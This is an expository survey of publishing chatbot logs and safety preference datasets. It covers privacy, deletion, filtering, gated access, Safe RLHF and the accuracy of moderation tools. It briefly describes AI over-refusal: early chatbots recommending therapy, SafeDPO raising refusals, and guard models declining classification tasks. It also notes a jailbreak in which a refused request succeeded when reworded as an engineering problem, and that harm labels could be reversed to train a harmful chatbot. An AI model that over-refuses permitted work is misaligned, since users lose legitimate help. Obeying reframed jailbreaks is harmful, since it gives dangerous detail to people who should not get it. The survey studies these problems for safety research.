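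Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in force since December of that year, lets the company publish users' inputs and the models' outputs, including personal information. Arena warns that others may copy what it publishes, accepts no responsibility for what they do with it, and tells users not to enter anything they would not want made public. Arena says it removes personal and sensitive data before a release, but it could change that practice, and users who accepted the policy's broader terms would have little ground for complaint.

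Most users probably don't understand any of this. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* observes that privacy policies are hard to read and that people have to accept them to use a chatbot. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes a clash between the privacy people say they want and what they disclose. I don't think a typical user's disclosures are better evidence of what they accept than their stated preferences, because the user is thinking about the answer to a question, not about a dataset that may appear two years later.

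For research on European users' data, Arena relies mainly on "legitimate interests", a legal ground other than consent under European data protection law, and it seeks consent where the law requires it. It does not treat acceptance of its terms as consent to everything.

### What deletion can achieve

Users in Europe and some American states can ask Arena to delete their data, though the right has exceptions. Arena may also have to refuse requests from people without an account, because it can't verify who they are. This is a large gap because the site long required no registration.

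A successful removal request affects only the copies that the publisher controls. WildChat's makers have removed the conversations of some users who asked, and *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people write stories with chatbots, used the updated version. But anyone who saved an earlier release still has those conversations. The releases overlap heavily, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) counts 758,979 conversations in the larger public release that were already in the first one. Deleting a conversation from a dataset also does not change a model already trained on it.

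*sharetrawl* has a stricter removal policy. After accepting a request, its maintainers drop the conversation at the next weekly update, erase all earlier versions from the repository, and require everyone with access to delete their own copies when notified. The hosting site showed 626 downloads in one month, so deleting those copies could depend on several hundred people acting on a message.

Researchers who build on a log can help by not creating more copies of it. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* releases data that others must complete with text from the official WildChat files, and Kireyev releases labels and matching keys without the conversations. If WildChat removes a user's text, anyone who rebuilds these datasets from the current release will not get it. This precaution takes little effort, and other projects have little reason not to adopt it.

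### The people who read it, and the law

Harmful text also affects the people who work with it. WildChat's creators masked personal details and labelled toxic prompts, but *The Garden of Forking Prompts* reports that erotic, explicit and toxic content was still prevalent through many rounds of annotation. The study examined how people revise stories and did not seek out such material. It warns that anyone who works with WildChat's story prompts will come across this content.

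This is good evidence of exposure, though it does not measure how much distress the reading causes. Researchers who study abuse know they will have to read it. A student hired to label edits to stories, or a volunteer asked which of two answers is better, has a stronger complaint. Removing flagged conversations spares many of these people, but so does tagging, if the project leader uses the tags to screen conversations before handing out the work.

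Some material may be illegal to hold whatever the purpose. Sexual text about children is the clearest case, since the law in some countries covers written material as well as images. When *sharetrawl*'s automatic screen catches such a conversation, the maintainers keep only a scrambled version of the link and none of the text. Personal data is a more common legal problem. European law treats information that can identify a person as personal data, so a log with imperfect masking may still count, and its holder may then have duties to the people in it.

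These legal reasons are strong but narrow. In most countries they don't apply to a racist joke or an explicit story about fictional adults, and such text makes up most of the flagged material in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

### Filtering before release

Filtering a dataset at release can remove a large share of it. The public version of WildChat-4.8M holds 3,199,860 conversations, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports that 1.54 million were removed as toxic. Those figures add up to about 4.74 million, so the toxicity filter does not explain roughly 60,000 of the missing conversations. Some of these may have been removed at users' request.

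The filter therefore removed about one conversation in three, but the share of users who wanted something toxic may be smaller. The public part is extremely repetitive. After the same study removed duplicates, conversations from the earlier release and languages other than English, 1,016,665 conversations remained. Dropping those with very common openings left only 247,830. If the toxic part is similarly repetitive, a fairly small number of people or automated scripts may have produced much of it.

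Filtering a dataset before release protects everyone who downloads it, including careless developers who would never have filtered it themselves. The filter's mistakes also affect all of these users, who cannot find or correct them using only the public version. Even a small error rate would produce many mistakes across 4.8 million conversations.

### Filtering before training

Developers can instead filter a dataset to suit each project. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) drops any conversation that an automatic toxicity classifier flags at a threshold of 0.7. A lower threshold would remove more harmful text but also more harmless text. Each project can change the threshold without affecting anyone else's data.

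*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) starts from the public version of WildChat, which should already be free of toxic conversations, and filters it again. One of its filters removes every conversation that mentions any of four characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, because a single prolific user had filled the log with stories about them. One character is called Yuri, so if the filter matches only the name, it will also discard questions about the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin. This hardly matters for a study of simulated users, but it would be strange to impose the same filter on everyone who uses WildChat.

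Filtering for training is also hard to check from outside. Feng and colleagues trained chatbots with DPO on pairs from several sources, including 33,000 from Chatbot Arena, and state that they ensured "all samples are safe", but do not explain how. LMSYS's full release also had 33,000 conversations, including flagged ones that it had kept on purpose. Removing even 3% would have left about 32,000, and removing ties, which have no preferred answer, would have left fewer still. Rounding could hide a very light filter, but a thorough one would probably have left noticeably fewer than 33,000.

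They ran Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on both answers in each pair in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and kept the pair only if the chosen answer was safe and the rejected one harmful. Of 161,000 pairs, 1,300 (less than 1%) met this condition.

Most of the discarded pairs probably contained two harmless answers and so provided no information about safety. But the rule also discards every pair in which the person chose the harmful answer over the safe one. Although that makes sense for training a chatbot to prefer safe answers, a researcher measuring how often people reward harmful ones needs those pairs. Whether training on the remaining pairs makes a chatbot safer is a separate question.

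### Conversations or messages, tools or people

Most of these filters remove whole conversations. This is simple and leaves no fragments, but one flagged message can lead to the deletion of twenty harmless ones. It also removes the messages that led up to the flagged one. Zeng and colleagues found that insults tend to build over a conversation, and researchers can't study how this happens if a filter has deleted every conversation in which it did.

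Removing single messages preserves more than removing whole conversations, but the remaining text may make no sense. If a filter deletes an explicit passage and leaves the user's "tell me more", the next answer will probably continue the passage. In preference data, each vote also compares two answers, so the publisher has to either drop the vote or keep the harmful answer.

Human reviewers can understand a joke or a quotation that confuses an automatic tool. OpenAssistant, an open project, built its preference dataset with volunteers who wrote prompts and answers, ranked the answers, and marked messages that were spam or broke the project's guidelines. This worked because the project was of moderate size and its contributors had signed up to help build a dataset. Human review would be very hard for a log of anonymous traffic. Reading all 4.8 million conversations in WildChat at one minute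 each would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work for one person.

Human review also exposes reviewers to the distressing text that filtering is partly meant to spare people from reading, and in a volunteer project those reviewers are unpaid. It is sensible to have a tool sort the conversations and people check the borderline ones, although the reviewers then see a much higher concentration of harmful text than an ordinary reader of the log would.

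### When a study needs what the filter removed

The main argument against filtering is that it can remove the cases a safety study is about. Kireyev, for example, wanted to know whether people stop using a chatbot after it refuses a request. A chatbot's wording is partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers an almost identical one. Comparing what users did next in the two cases comes close to an experiment, provided that nothing else about the requests differs. Simply comparing users who were refused with everyone else would mislead, because people who ask for harmful things may differ from other users.

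Models seldom refuse harmless requests, so he needed the risky ones. He kept only conversations whose first user message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool. For many of the models, he used the full version of WildChat, which includes the conversations missing from the public version. He notes that those conversations provide most of the variation his method depends on.

He got precise enough estimates in 13 cases, each pairing one model with one set of conversations. In seven, refusals made users less likely to send another message. The drop ranged from about 3 percentage points for GPT-4o to 17 for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect. With only the public version, he would have had far fewer refusals to compare, and the conversations most likely to cause them would have been missing.

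The finding matters to anyone weighing the harm of a refusal against the harm of an answer, and companies have an obvious interest in the result. Without public logs, outsiders could not check what companies report, as *The Garden of Forking Prompts* argues despite its complaints about explicit content.

### Access on conditions

The usual compromise is gated access, in which the publisher keeps the harmful conversations but gives them only to people who accept certain conditions or whose requests it approves. The three best-known gated logs differ in where they apply these restrictions.

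Users must accept a licence to access any of LMSYS-Chat-1M. The licence forbids them to identify people in the conversations or pass the data on, and it lets LMSYS require them to delete their copies. WildChat has a filtered version that anyone can download and a full version with restricted access. The maintainers of *sharetrawl* approve every request by hand and set the most conditions of the three. Users must keep to non-commercial purposes and apply their own filters before training, and they may not try to identify people or redistribute the data.

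WildChat's arrangement is the most convenient, because most projects don't need the toxic conversations and can start work at once, but it does little for privacy. Restricting access to the toxic conversations protects readers from offensive text, while the 3.2 million conversations in the open version still contain personal details and user identifiers. Pham and colleagues linked users' conversations in this version. The licence for LMSYS-Chat-1M gives more protection to someone whose cover letter is in the dataset, because it at least forbids attempts to identify them.

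Probably none of these gates would stop a determined person. Anyone who downloads the dataset can post a copy elsewhere, and whoever finds that copy can skip the conditions. The publisher may never find out, and a university group or volunteer maintainer that did would be unlikely to sue over a dataset it gave away for free. A promise not to identify anyone in the data is even harder to enforce, because a person can break it in private without leaving a trace.

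Gates probably do more to prevent carelessness than deliberate misuse. They make people read the warning at least once, and they keep the files away from programs that scrape the open web for training text. They also give the publisher a record of who has the data, which it needs to pass on demands to delete a conversation. These benefits to the people in the logs and to hurried developers seem well worth the inconvenience of gating a whole log. A publisher should still remove the most dangerous material altogether.

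Restricting access mainly inconveniences honest researchers. Approving requests by hand takes time, and a student without a known institution may find it harder to persuade a maintainer. Kireyev's release reduces this inconvenience somewhat because he shares the refusal labels and moderation scores separately from the text. Other researchers can check much of his statistical work without access to the full WildChat, and they need to apply only if they want to read the conversations.

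## The case for collecting harmful conversations on purpose and labelling harm separately

Some researchers think a preference dataset should include harmful conversations by design, with labels that record what is wrong with them. Publishers who flag, filter or gate harmful conversations, by contrast, mostly handle material that users happened to supply. The researchers point out that ordinary votes show what a user wanted but not whether a chatbot should have provided it. A collector who pays people to judge answers can ask them about harm directly, and can also choose which harms to cover, whereas the harmful material on an open site may be mostly erotica.

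### Anthropic's two tasks

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built HH-RLHF by running two separate tasks. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked a model for text-based help, such as answering a question or editing a document. In the red-teaming task, workers tried to make the model use toxic language or assist with a harmful goal, such as planning a bank robbery.

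After each message, the worker saw two answers. In the helpfulness task they picked the more helpful and honest one, and in the red-teaming task they picked the more harmful one. The conversation then continued from the answer they picked.

A preference model has to give better answers higher scores, so Bai and colleagues reversed the red-teaming choices. If a worker picked answer A as more harmful, the pair counts as a preference for B. They also discarded any comparison where the worker expressed only the weakest level of preference, so the data contain no ties.

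The project collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. A typical conversation holds about four comparisons, which suggests roughly 11,000 red-teaming conversations. Workers aimed almost all of these attacks at the project's first model. No red-teaming comparisons came from the later chatbots, which Anthropic had trained on human feedback.

Bai and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let the workers use their own judgment. They thought human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down as rules. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller dataset with more checking.

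However, the crowd was small, and at one stage about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Without a definition of harm, it is hard to tell whether a disagreement came from carelessness or from different ideas of harm.

### The tension between the two halves

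Asking workers to pick the more harmful answer let them trick the model as thoroughly as possible, which suited Anthropic's other research on harmful behaviour. It was also easier to understand, since some workers in early trials were confused when asked to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful answer.

Bai and colleagues nevertheless advise others who want to train harmless chatbots not to copy this design. Because each red-teaming conversation continues from the worse answer, it tends to get worse as it goes on. A model can learn from the pairs what to avoid, but beyond the first turn they give little guidance on how to reply really well to a harmful request. Such a reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues call a model that can do this a "hostage negotiator".

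A flat refusal is much easier to learn and already earns a high score. Some of the researchers' early chatbots were too cautious and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Using more helpfulness prompts in the final stage of training partly fixed this. For future datasets, the researchers recommend that people mostly choose the better answer, so that conversations improve as they go on.

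The helpfulness and harmlessness halves of the data also pull a preference model in opposite directions. When Bai and colleagues trained a model on only one half, it did much worse than chance on the other. A model that has seen only helpfulness data learns to reward detailed, obliging answers, and an obliging answer to someone planning a robbery is usually the worse one. Models trained on both halves learned to judge both qualities, and larger models did so better. Giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight cut the smallest model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4%, but the largest model's by only 1.5%. Part of the conflict therefore came from using small models, so larger models can reduce it, as can better labels.

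### Judging each answer as well as comparing two

Anthropic's labels are relative, so they don't show whether the less harmful answer in a pair was acceptable. Two datasets from Peking University also include an absolute judgment of each answer.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took opening questions from red-teaming conversations, including those Anthropic had published, and used a small open model, Alpaca-7B, to write several answers to each. Annotators first judged each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and terrorism. A pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category, so a harmful question can be part of a safe pair. For example, if someone asks how to steal from a grocery shop and the model replies that stealing is illegal and can have serious consequences, the pair is safe.

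The annotators then ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking ignores harm, so accurate instructions for making methamphetamine count as both very helpful and extremely harmful. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer has to come above every unsafe one.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses the same basic design with 19 categories of harm and adds three levels of severity. A person can deal with minor harm without outside help. Moderate harm needs the authorities or professionals to step in, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. The dataset also includes merged preferences, in which annotators weighed helpfulness and harm together, so that others could compare merged and separate labelling.

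| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct prompts | 16,851 | about 44,600 |
| Question-answer pairs with safety labels | 333,963 | about 265,000 |
| Comparisons between answers | 361,903 for each ranking | about 166,800 |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19 |
| Severity levels | none | 3 |

The BeaverTails figure for safety labels counts repeated judgments. It covers 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, each of which about three people labelled on average.

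The agreement rates in BeaverTails are good evidence for absolute labels. Annotators agreed on whether an answer was safe 81.68% of the time, but on which of two answers was less harmful only 60.91% of the time, and on which was more helpful 62.39% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. Some of the difference may come from pairs that are hard to rank because both answers are refusals or are equally bad. Even so, a developer can rely on the safety label much more than on the ranking.

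For PKU-SafeRLHF, agreement among crowdworkers, quality checkers, managers, researchers and GPT-4 ranged from 82.3% to 88.2%. Annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels and reasoning before they decided, so some of the agreement may reflect people accepting its suggestions.

Recording the type of harm also helps people who disagree with the collector's policy. The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines treat "organized unauthorized medium-scale protests" as moderate harm, and organising a movement for regional independence as severe harm to national security. Many developers would not want a chatbot to learn these judgements. Because the labels include the category, they can find the pairs marked only for public order or national security and leave them out. HH-RLHF has no such labels, so people who disagree with its choices cannot filter it this way.

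### What a merged preference hides

The most common alternative is to ask people which answer is better overall. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what this can hide. Someone asks how to become a serial killer. Answer A refuses and explains the legal risks, while answer B gives a complete, well-organised response.

Suppose ten annotators pick the better of two answers, A and B. Some judge mainly by how well each answer follows the request and others by how dangerous it is, and A wins by six votes to four. A preference model that fits these votes will score A about 0.4 higher than B, since 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)) is about 0.6.

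Now suppose the same ten people answer two questions. Nine find B more helpful, and nine find A less harmful. Each vote produces a gap of about 2.2, the first in favour of B and the second in favour of A. The annotators also mark A as safe and B as unsafe. The apparent near tie came from two clear judgments that conflicted, and the developer can decide how to weigh them instead of leaving that to the ten people who happened to vote.

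Real annotators often disagree, but Dai and colleagues found that they agreed slightly more often when asked about helpfulness and safety separately. Agreement was 61.65% with a single merged question, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety with separate questions. The difference was larger in quality inspections, where the approval rate was at least 90% for separate labels and below 80% for merged ones.

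In other pairs, both answers are harmful. One prompt in PKU-SafeRLHF asks for the best way to steal classified information from a government database. Annotators found the first answer more helpful and the second less harmful, but they marked both as unsafe and rated their harm as severe. A single preference label that combined helpfulness and harmlessness would record only which answer they preferred.

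### Reward, cost and a limit

Safe RLHF is a training method that uses both kinds of label. Dai and colleagues train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings in the usual way, and a second preference model, the cost model, to give higher scores to more harmful answers.

Safety labels fix the point on the scale that separates safe answers from unsafe ones, which rankings alone don't do. Dai and colleagues treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. Training pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. An answer with a cost of 2 then has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%, of being unsafe, and an answer with a cost of −2 has a probability of about 12%.

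The chatbot is then trained to solve this problem:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Here x is a prompt, y is the chatbot's answer, R is the reward and C is the cost. E is the average over prompts and answers. The developer chooses d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead limits the average cost to at most d, so a smaller d is stricter in that paper.

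Dai and colleagues apply the limit during training by scaling the cost by a multiplier, usually written λ, and subtracting the result from the reward. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harmful answers are penalized more heavily. Once the chatbot is within the limit, λ falls and training gives more weight to helpfulness again. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also handle images, tracks a moving average of the cost and adjusts the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ above zero.

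Dai and colleagues compared adjusting the weight on harm during training with fixing it in advance at one of seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low fixed weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable one.

After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model considerably more helpful than the original. However, the test was fairly close to the training, since its prompts covered the same 14 categories and included some from each round of red teaming. The method also handled only single questions and answers, not longer conversations.

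It is less clear how much of the gain came from separating the labels. In BeaverTails, GPT-4 preferred the Safe RLHF model to the original Alpaca for helpfulness in 85.57% of comparisons and for harmlessness in 82.57%. For a model trained on merged preferences, the figures were 65.07% and 68.64%. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the advantage of separate labels was smaller, at 3 to 6 percentage points for helpfulness and 0.4 to 6 for harmlessness. In both studies the models also differed in training method, because the merged preferences had no separate harm score to limit. The results are therefore stronger evidence for combining separate labels with Safe RLHF training than for the labels alone.

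The limit applies to the average cost, so a chatbot can meet it and still give a very harmful answer. If nine answers each have a cost of −2 and a tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which meets the limit with d set at 0.5. Dai and colleagues started from a stricter goal, in which no answer could have a cost above zero, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that tighten the limit. HC-RLHF replaces the average with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

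The labels could also help someone train a harmful chatbot. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a bad actor could reverse the objective to reward harmful answers instead of limiting them. A dataset that sorts answers by harm makes this easier than an unsorted chat log does. The danger is probably limited in these two datasets, because small models wrote the answers and the published examples are vague. It would be much greater if a collector used a current frontier model and asked for expert detail.

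### How later recipes combine safety and helpfulness

Meta soon used separate scores to train a widely used chatbot, *Llama 2* (2023). It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because training a single model to do well on both can be difficult. The safety model's training data came mostly from Meta's own safety data and the harmlessness half of Anthropic's dataset. Helpfulness data made up the remaining tenth.

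*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) makes the same division. It trains a helpfulness model on general preference pairs and a smaller safety model on answers to adversarial prompts. Expert annotators compared those answers for safety violations.

OpenAI combined the two scores differently for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that multiplies an answer's helpfulness score by its safety score, both between 0 and 1. For example, a detailed answer to a dangerous request might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A refusal with an explanation and a safe alternative might be just as safe but score 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6.

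Multiplying the scores avoids the problem with averages, because a safe answer to one prompt can't make up for a harmful answer to another. It also rewards something close to the "hostage negotiator" behaviour that models didn't learn from Anthropic's data. The safety score measures how well an answer follows a written policy, whereas in 2022 Anthropic had workers judge harm by intuition. In a controlled comparison with a model trained mainly to refuse, the new method made the model more helpful and its answers to ambiguous requests safer, while safety on openly malicious requests stayed about the same.

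DPO has no preference model to split in two, so the harm labels have to be used to change the pairs themselves. SafeDPO, a variant, swaps the two answers if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, and drops the pair if both are unsafe. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, tested both methods on several open models using PKU-SafeRLHF. Both made the models much safer but also increased over-refusal and lowered answer quality.

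One likely reason is that most of the dataset's prompts are meant to be harmful, so few of them would be wrong to refuse. Even a dataset with good harm labels needs harmless examples, such as those in Nvidia's safety pairs for Nemotron 3 Nano.

Other recent work uses a single score for every quality. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train a reward model to predict the severity labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, and use two general datasets for separate tests of helpfulness and overall quality. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, pool 436,000 preference samples from ten datasets to train one reward model for text, images and video. A third of the prompts in their image benchmark concern safety, so they evidently expect the same score to cover safety and accuracy. A single score is cheaper and simpler, but when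 the model scores a bad answer above a better one, a developer can't easily tell which quality it got wrong.

### Invented attacks and real misuse

The main argument for publishing real conversations is that invented attacks differ from real misuse. This is also an objection to collecting harmful conversations on purpose. Suh and Chang's results suggest that the objection applies to HH-RLHF, and therefore to BeaverTails, which reuses opening questions from HH-RLHF's red-teamers.

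PKU-SafeRLHF is even further from real use. Language models wrote 77.6% of its prompts after being given a harm category, some examples and safety rules to break. Another step added invented background to make the prompts longer and more varied. One example for this step adds a complaint about the factory's treatment fees to a question about secretly dumping industrial wastewater.

The harmful purpose tends to be explicit in such prompts, whereas a real user has good reason to hide it. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 refused a request for technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge, but provided them when the same request was worded as an engineering problem. They blame training that focuses on the user's apparent intent, not invented prompts. Still, a chatbot that learns mainly from openly criminal requests could easily develop the same weakness.

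Supporters of deliberate collection can reply that training data do not have to match real use in every respect. Measuring how often people ask for something requires a representative sample, but a log of real use may contain too few rare and serious requests to train a chatbot to handle them. Conversations about self-harm, for example, are rare in LMSYS-Chat-1M, whereas a collector can ask for as many as the training requires.

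Collectors can also attack the model they are currently training. From the second round of Safe RLHF onward, researchers attacked the latest version and added prompts that exposed weaknesses the original dataset did not cover. Logs are a poor source of such attacks because they record requests to older models. HH-RLHF has the same limitation, since its red-teaming data come almost entirely from attacks on the project's first model.

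This reply is convincing about training but much less so about testing. The 2.45% rate of harmful answers in Safe RLHF is weak evidence of how the chatbot would behave with anonymous visitors, who have their own aims and can keep rewording a request.

The objection also concerns invented prompts, not separate harm labels, which can be used with real prompts too. Yuan and colleagues graded safety and helpfulness separately on about 9,000 real prompts from ChatGPT. Outside researchers could ask annotators to label answers to the harmful requests in WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M in the same way, if the publishers have kept those requests.

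## How well automatic tags find unsafe conversations

Publishers of large chat logs depend on automatic tools, whether they delete the conversations a tool flags or keep them with a tag. A harmful conversation that the tool misses stays in the dataset unmarked either way, so misses hurt both approaches about equally. False alarms do more damage when publishers delete, because users of the dataset can't recover the wrongly deleted conversations.

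### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that the tool flags. In this hypothetical log of 1,000 conversations, "unsafe" means unsafe under the publisher's policy.

| | Really unsafe | Really safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 45 | 905 | 950 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

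Precision is 45/50, or 0.9, and recall is 45/90, or 0.5. The tool is right about 950 of the 1,000 conversations, but a tool that never flagged anything would be right about 910. Researchers therefore usually report F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.64 here. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Precision alone can mislead because a tool can score well on it by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content, as *TRACE* (2026) points out.

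If OpenAI's tool had the same precision and recall on LMSYS-Chat-1M, about 49,000 of the 54,427 conversations it flagged would actually be unsafe. These would be half of all the unsafe conversations in the dataset, which would total about 98,000. Deleting every flagged conversation would leave about 49,000 unsafe ones and cut their share of the dataset from 9.8% to 5.2%. It would also remove about 5,400 harmless conversations.

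Zheng and colleagues did not measure precision or recall for the log as a whole, though they suspected that recall was low.

### A test built from the tool's misses

Their suspicion came from reading sample conversations, where they found many harmful messages the tool had not flagged. In one, a teacher offers to show a class of boys how to hang a person. Zheng and colleagues used such misses to build a test of 110 messages, which they labelled by hand. It has 25 harmless messages and 85 toxic ones that version 005 of OpenAI's tool had missed, with about 20 messages for each of the tool's five categories.

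The tools had to detect harm and identify the right category. The score is micro-F1, a single F1 calculated from the pooled decisions on all categories. The prompts for the chat models defined the categories, and in a second run they also included one worked example.

| Tool | Definitions only | With one example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned for moderation | 0.65 | 0.70 |
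| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool, version 006 | 0.36 | not tested |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Anthropic's Claude-2 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The 0.36 doesn't show that the tool misses most harmful messages, because the toxic messages in the test were chosen from those that version 005 had missed. Version 005 therefore has a recall of zero on them. Version 006 probably shares many of its predecessor's blind spots, so it would most likely do much better on all the harmful messages in the log. The comparison with GPT-4 is also unfair, because nobody picked messages that GPT-4 had missed. The test does show that version 005 missed some harmful messages and that version 006 still missed many of them, including a request for a story involving rape.

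The fine-tuning result is more informative. Zheng and colleagues took the top 1,000 flagged messages in each category, added 1,000 ordinary ones, and had GPT-4 write an explanation of each label. They also mixed in 3,000 ShareGPT conversations for variety. Training on this material raised Vicuna-7B's score from 0.35 to 0.65. A small open model thus learned to recognise messages that OpenAI's tool had missed by training on messages that the tool had caught. GPT-4's explanations probably contributed to this gain, but the result is still a good argument for publishing flagged messages.

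The lowest scores were due to refusals. Llama-2-7B-chat declined nearly every task and Claude-2 declined some, apparently because they responded to the harmful text instead of the instruction to classify it. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of whether they could recognise harm.

### ToxicChat

A random sample of messages gives a fairer estimate of recall than one selected for difficulty. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled users' opening messages from the Vicuna website between 30 March and 12 April 2023. They ran Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, and treated messages that scored below about 0.04 as harmless. In a trial, this step missed 1 of 48 toxic messages, and it reduced the labelling by about 60%. Four of the researchers labelled the remaining messages, discussed their disagreements, and used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages they had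 missed.

The finished dataset has 10,166 messages, about 7% of them toxic. In the trial, the annotators agreed on 96% of 720 messages. That is good agreement, though less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each marked 7% of messages as toxic at random would agree about 87% of the time.

Lin and colleagues tested four existing tools. They also trained the same small classifier on several older datasets and on half of ToxicChat, and tested each version on the other half.

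| Tool, or data used to train the new classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Perspective | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| HateBERT, a model built on Reddit posts | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| ToxDectRoberta, a model built on tweets | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| New classifier: hate speech on Twitter | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| New classifier: Jigsaw's toxic comments | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
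| New classifier: conversations with three earlier chatbots | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| New classifier: six older datasets combined | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| New classifier: ToxicChat | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Perspective's flags were nearly always correct, but it flagged almost no messages. HateBERT flagged many messages, with no better precision than random flagging.

Classifiers trained on social media did badly because people write to chatbots differently. Twitter users state their views, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, often politely. One user asked for "an IQ ranking based on people's races" and added "Thanks!", a message with no abuse for a classifier to detect. The gap was wider for jailbreaks, where the Twitter and Jigsaw classifiers caught 8% and 5%, compared with 84% for the one trained on ToxicChat. Giving that classifier the chatbot's answer as well made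 no significant difference.

The 0.72 somewhat overstates how well the classifier detects toxicity, because the training and test messages came from the same two weeks and were labelled by the same four annotators. The classifier may have learned those annotators' habits as well as what makes a message toxic.

ToxicChat's recall of 0.12 for OpenAI's tool doesn't carry over to LMSYS-Chat-1M either. It would imply about 390,000 unsafe conversations, or 39% of the log, which is hard to believe when annotators found 7% of opening messages toxic. The log also covers four more months, and the tool's version may have changed in that time. A rough guess at the tool's recall on the log's opening messages is about 0.48. This assumes that the tool flagged 4% of them, a little less than the 5% of whole conversations it flagged, that 7% of them were toxic, and that its precision was the same as on ToxicChat.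 The hypothetical figure of 0.5 is therefore at least plausible.

### Guard models

Most new tools since 2023 have been guard models, language models trained to judge whether a request or an answer breaks a safety policy. They score far higher on ToxicChat than the 2023 tools did. These F1 scores for users' requests come from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), in which Alibaba's Qwen team compares its guard models with earlier ones. Aegis is a safety benchmark with a stricter policy.

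| Guard model | ToxicChat | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| WildGuard | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| NemoGuard | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The last two rows show the same model, Qwen3Guard, at two settings. It sorts messages into safe, unsafe and controversial, and the strict setting counts controversial messages as unsafe while the loose one counts them as safe. The strict setting scores much better than the loose one on Aegis and much worse on ToxicChat, so much of the apparent error reflects different policies on what counts as unsafe.

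*RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares more recent models on a broader set of benchmarks. The best F1 is 0.84 for requests and 0.82 for answers. The paper's own largest guard model comes close to both scores and takes 57 milliseconds per exchange, so it could process a million exchanges in about 16 hours. Anyone with the full text of a 2023 log can therefore replace its tags with much better ones in a day or so, which strengthens the case for keeping unsafe conversations and flagging them.

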